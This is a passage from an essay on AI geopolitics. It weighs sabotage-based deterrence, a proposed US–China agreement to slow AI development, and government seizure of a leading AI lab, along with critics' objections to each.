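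Threats of sabotage could preserve several AI powers even after their models were no longer at parity, since a country two years behind in AI may still be able to cut off a data center's electricity. It would have time to notice the project and act against a two-year lead, but might have only weeks if a six-month lead was about to become decisive in a fast takeoff.

The main objection is that sabotage could start a war. As the leader's security improves, hacking and covert sabotage may stop working, leaving missiles as the only credible threat. A country might then bomb a data center because it wrongly believed a dangerous training run was under way. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but the warning of an AI takeoff would come from experts who disagree with one another, as the critical post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* and its discussion point out.

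Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would probably also be temporary. Better algorithms and chips keep reducing the size of the data center that a dangerous project needs, and bombing can't destroy an algorithm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think that deterrence deserves study, because a race could also lead to nuclear war, and they can't tell whether deterrence or a race is riskier.

### Agreements to slow down

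In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In its announcement, the project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

In *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the deal would work between countries that don't trust each other. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centers that both sides could inspect. The planners expect to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and they calculate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

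Both countries would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Companies would have to publish their training methods, which would let followers catch up. If the deal collapsed, the data centers built under it would be destroyed, so nobody could restart the race with far more computing power than before.

Plan A would deliberately create parity. It would even limit economic growth, because small differences in growth rates compound. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years.

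Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a stricter arrangement in which a coalition led by the same two countries would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research until it was safe to continue. People could keep using today's safe AI.

The most serious objection to Plan A concerns what each country would have to give up. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that China would like the deal because it offers access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and that Washington would reject it for the same reasons. Beijing would see a deal that kept the American lead as containment.

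Near-parity reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The United States would lose much less by giving up a six-month lead than a two-year lead, but China would have less reason to make concessions to escape the shorter lead. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that a rising power would accept such an invasive agreement because of an eight-month gap. One of the planners, replying for the group, conceded that a gap this small would weaken the case for China signing, but said it would make the United States more interested.

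The same post criticizes Plan A for having no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to learn on the job, American regulators want it banned, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. The planner replied that even this would be better than no agreement. That may be true, but each country would be giving its main rival the power to wreck its economy without knowing how they would resolve their first serious dispute.

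"Racing to the Precipice" also suggests that the plan's openness could be a risk. Openness clearly helps only while the limits on capabilities hold. If they failed and enmity stayed high, the two sides would be racing with full knowledge of each other's progress.

Kokotajlo doesn't expect the plan to happen. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who present an interview with him, the plan's authors give it or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance, and he sees a roughly 15 percent risk of total catastrophe even if the plan happens. He doesn't think verification is the main obstacle, since the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion.

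### Seizure by a government

A government could end parity among its own companies by taking control of one of them. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. In 2026 the US government had Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models withdrawn, which showed that it can act against a leading developer.

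State control could supply the coordination that Davidson thinks the United States lacks. A state project could keep its discoveries secret and take over the other companies' chips, instead of competing to sell technology abroad. A six-month lead over China that would normally disappear might then last, or grow to two years.

The main objection is that the people controlling the project could turn it against their own country. Kokotajlo observes that a president can't easily use nuclear weapons to become a dictator, whereas superintelligence would be extremely useful in a domestic power struggle. Even *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a guide to running such a project safely, tells managers to prepare for "internal power grabs" as well as theft and military threats. Davidson suggests that a small group that had staged a coup might be especially willing to cut off trade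 and try to outgrow the rest of the world economically.

A state takeover could also provoke the responses it was meant to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that the United States and China were not yet racing, partly because governments were investing so little in frontier AI. China would find it hard to see a takeover as anything but the start of a race, and the project would be an obvious target for sabotage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that the United States relies on Chinese manufacturers for key data center components, many of which could be compromised.
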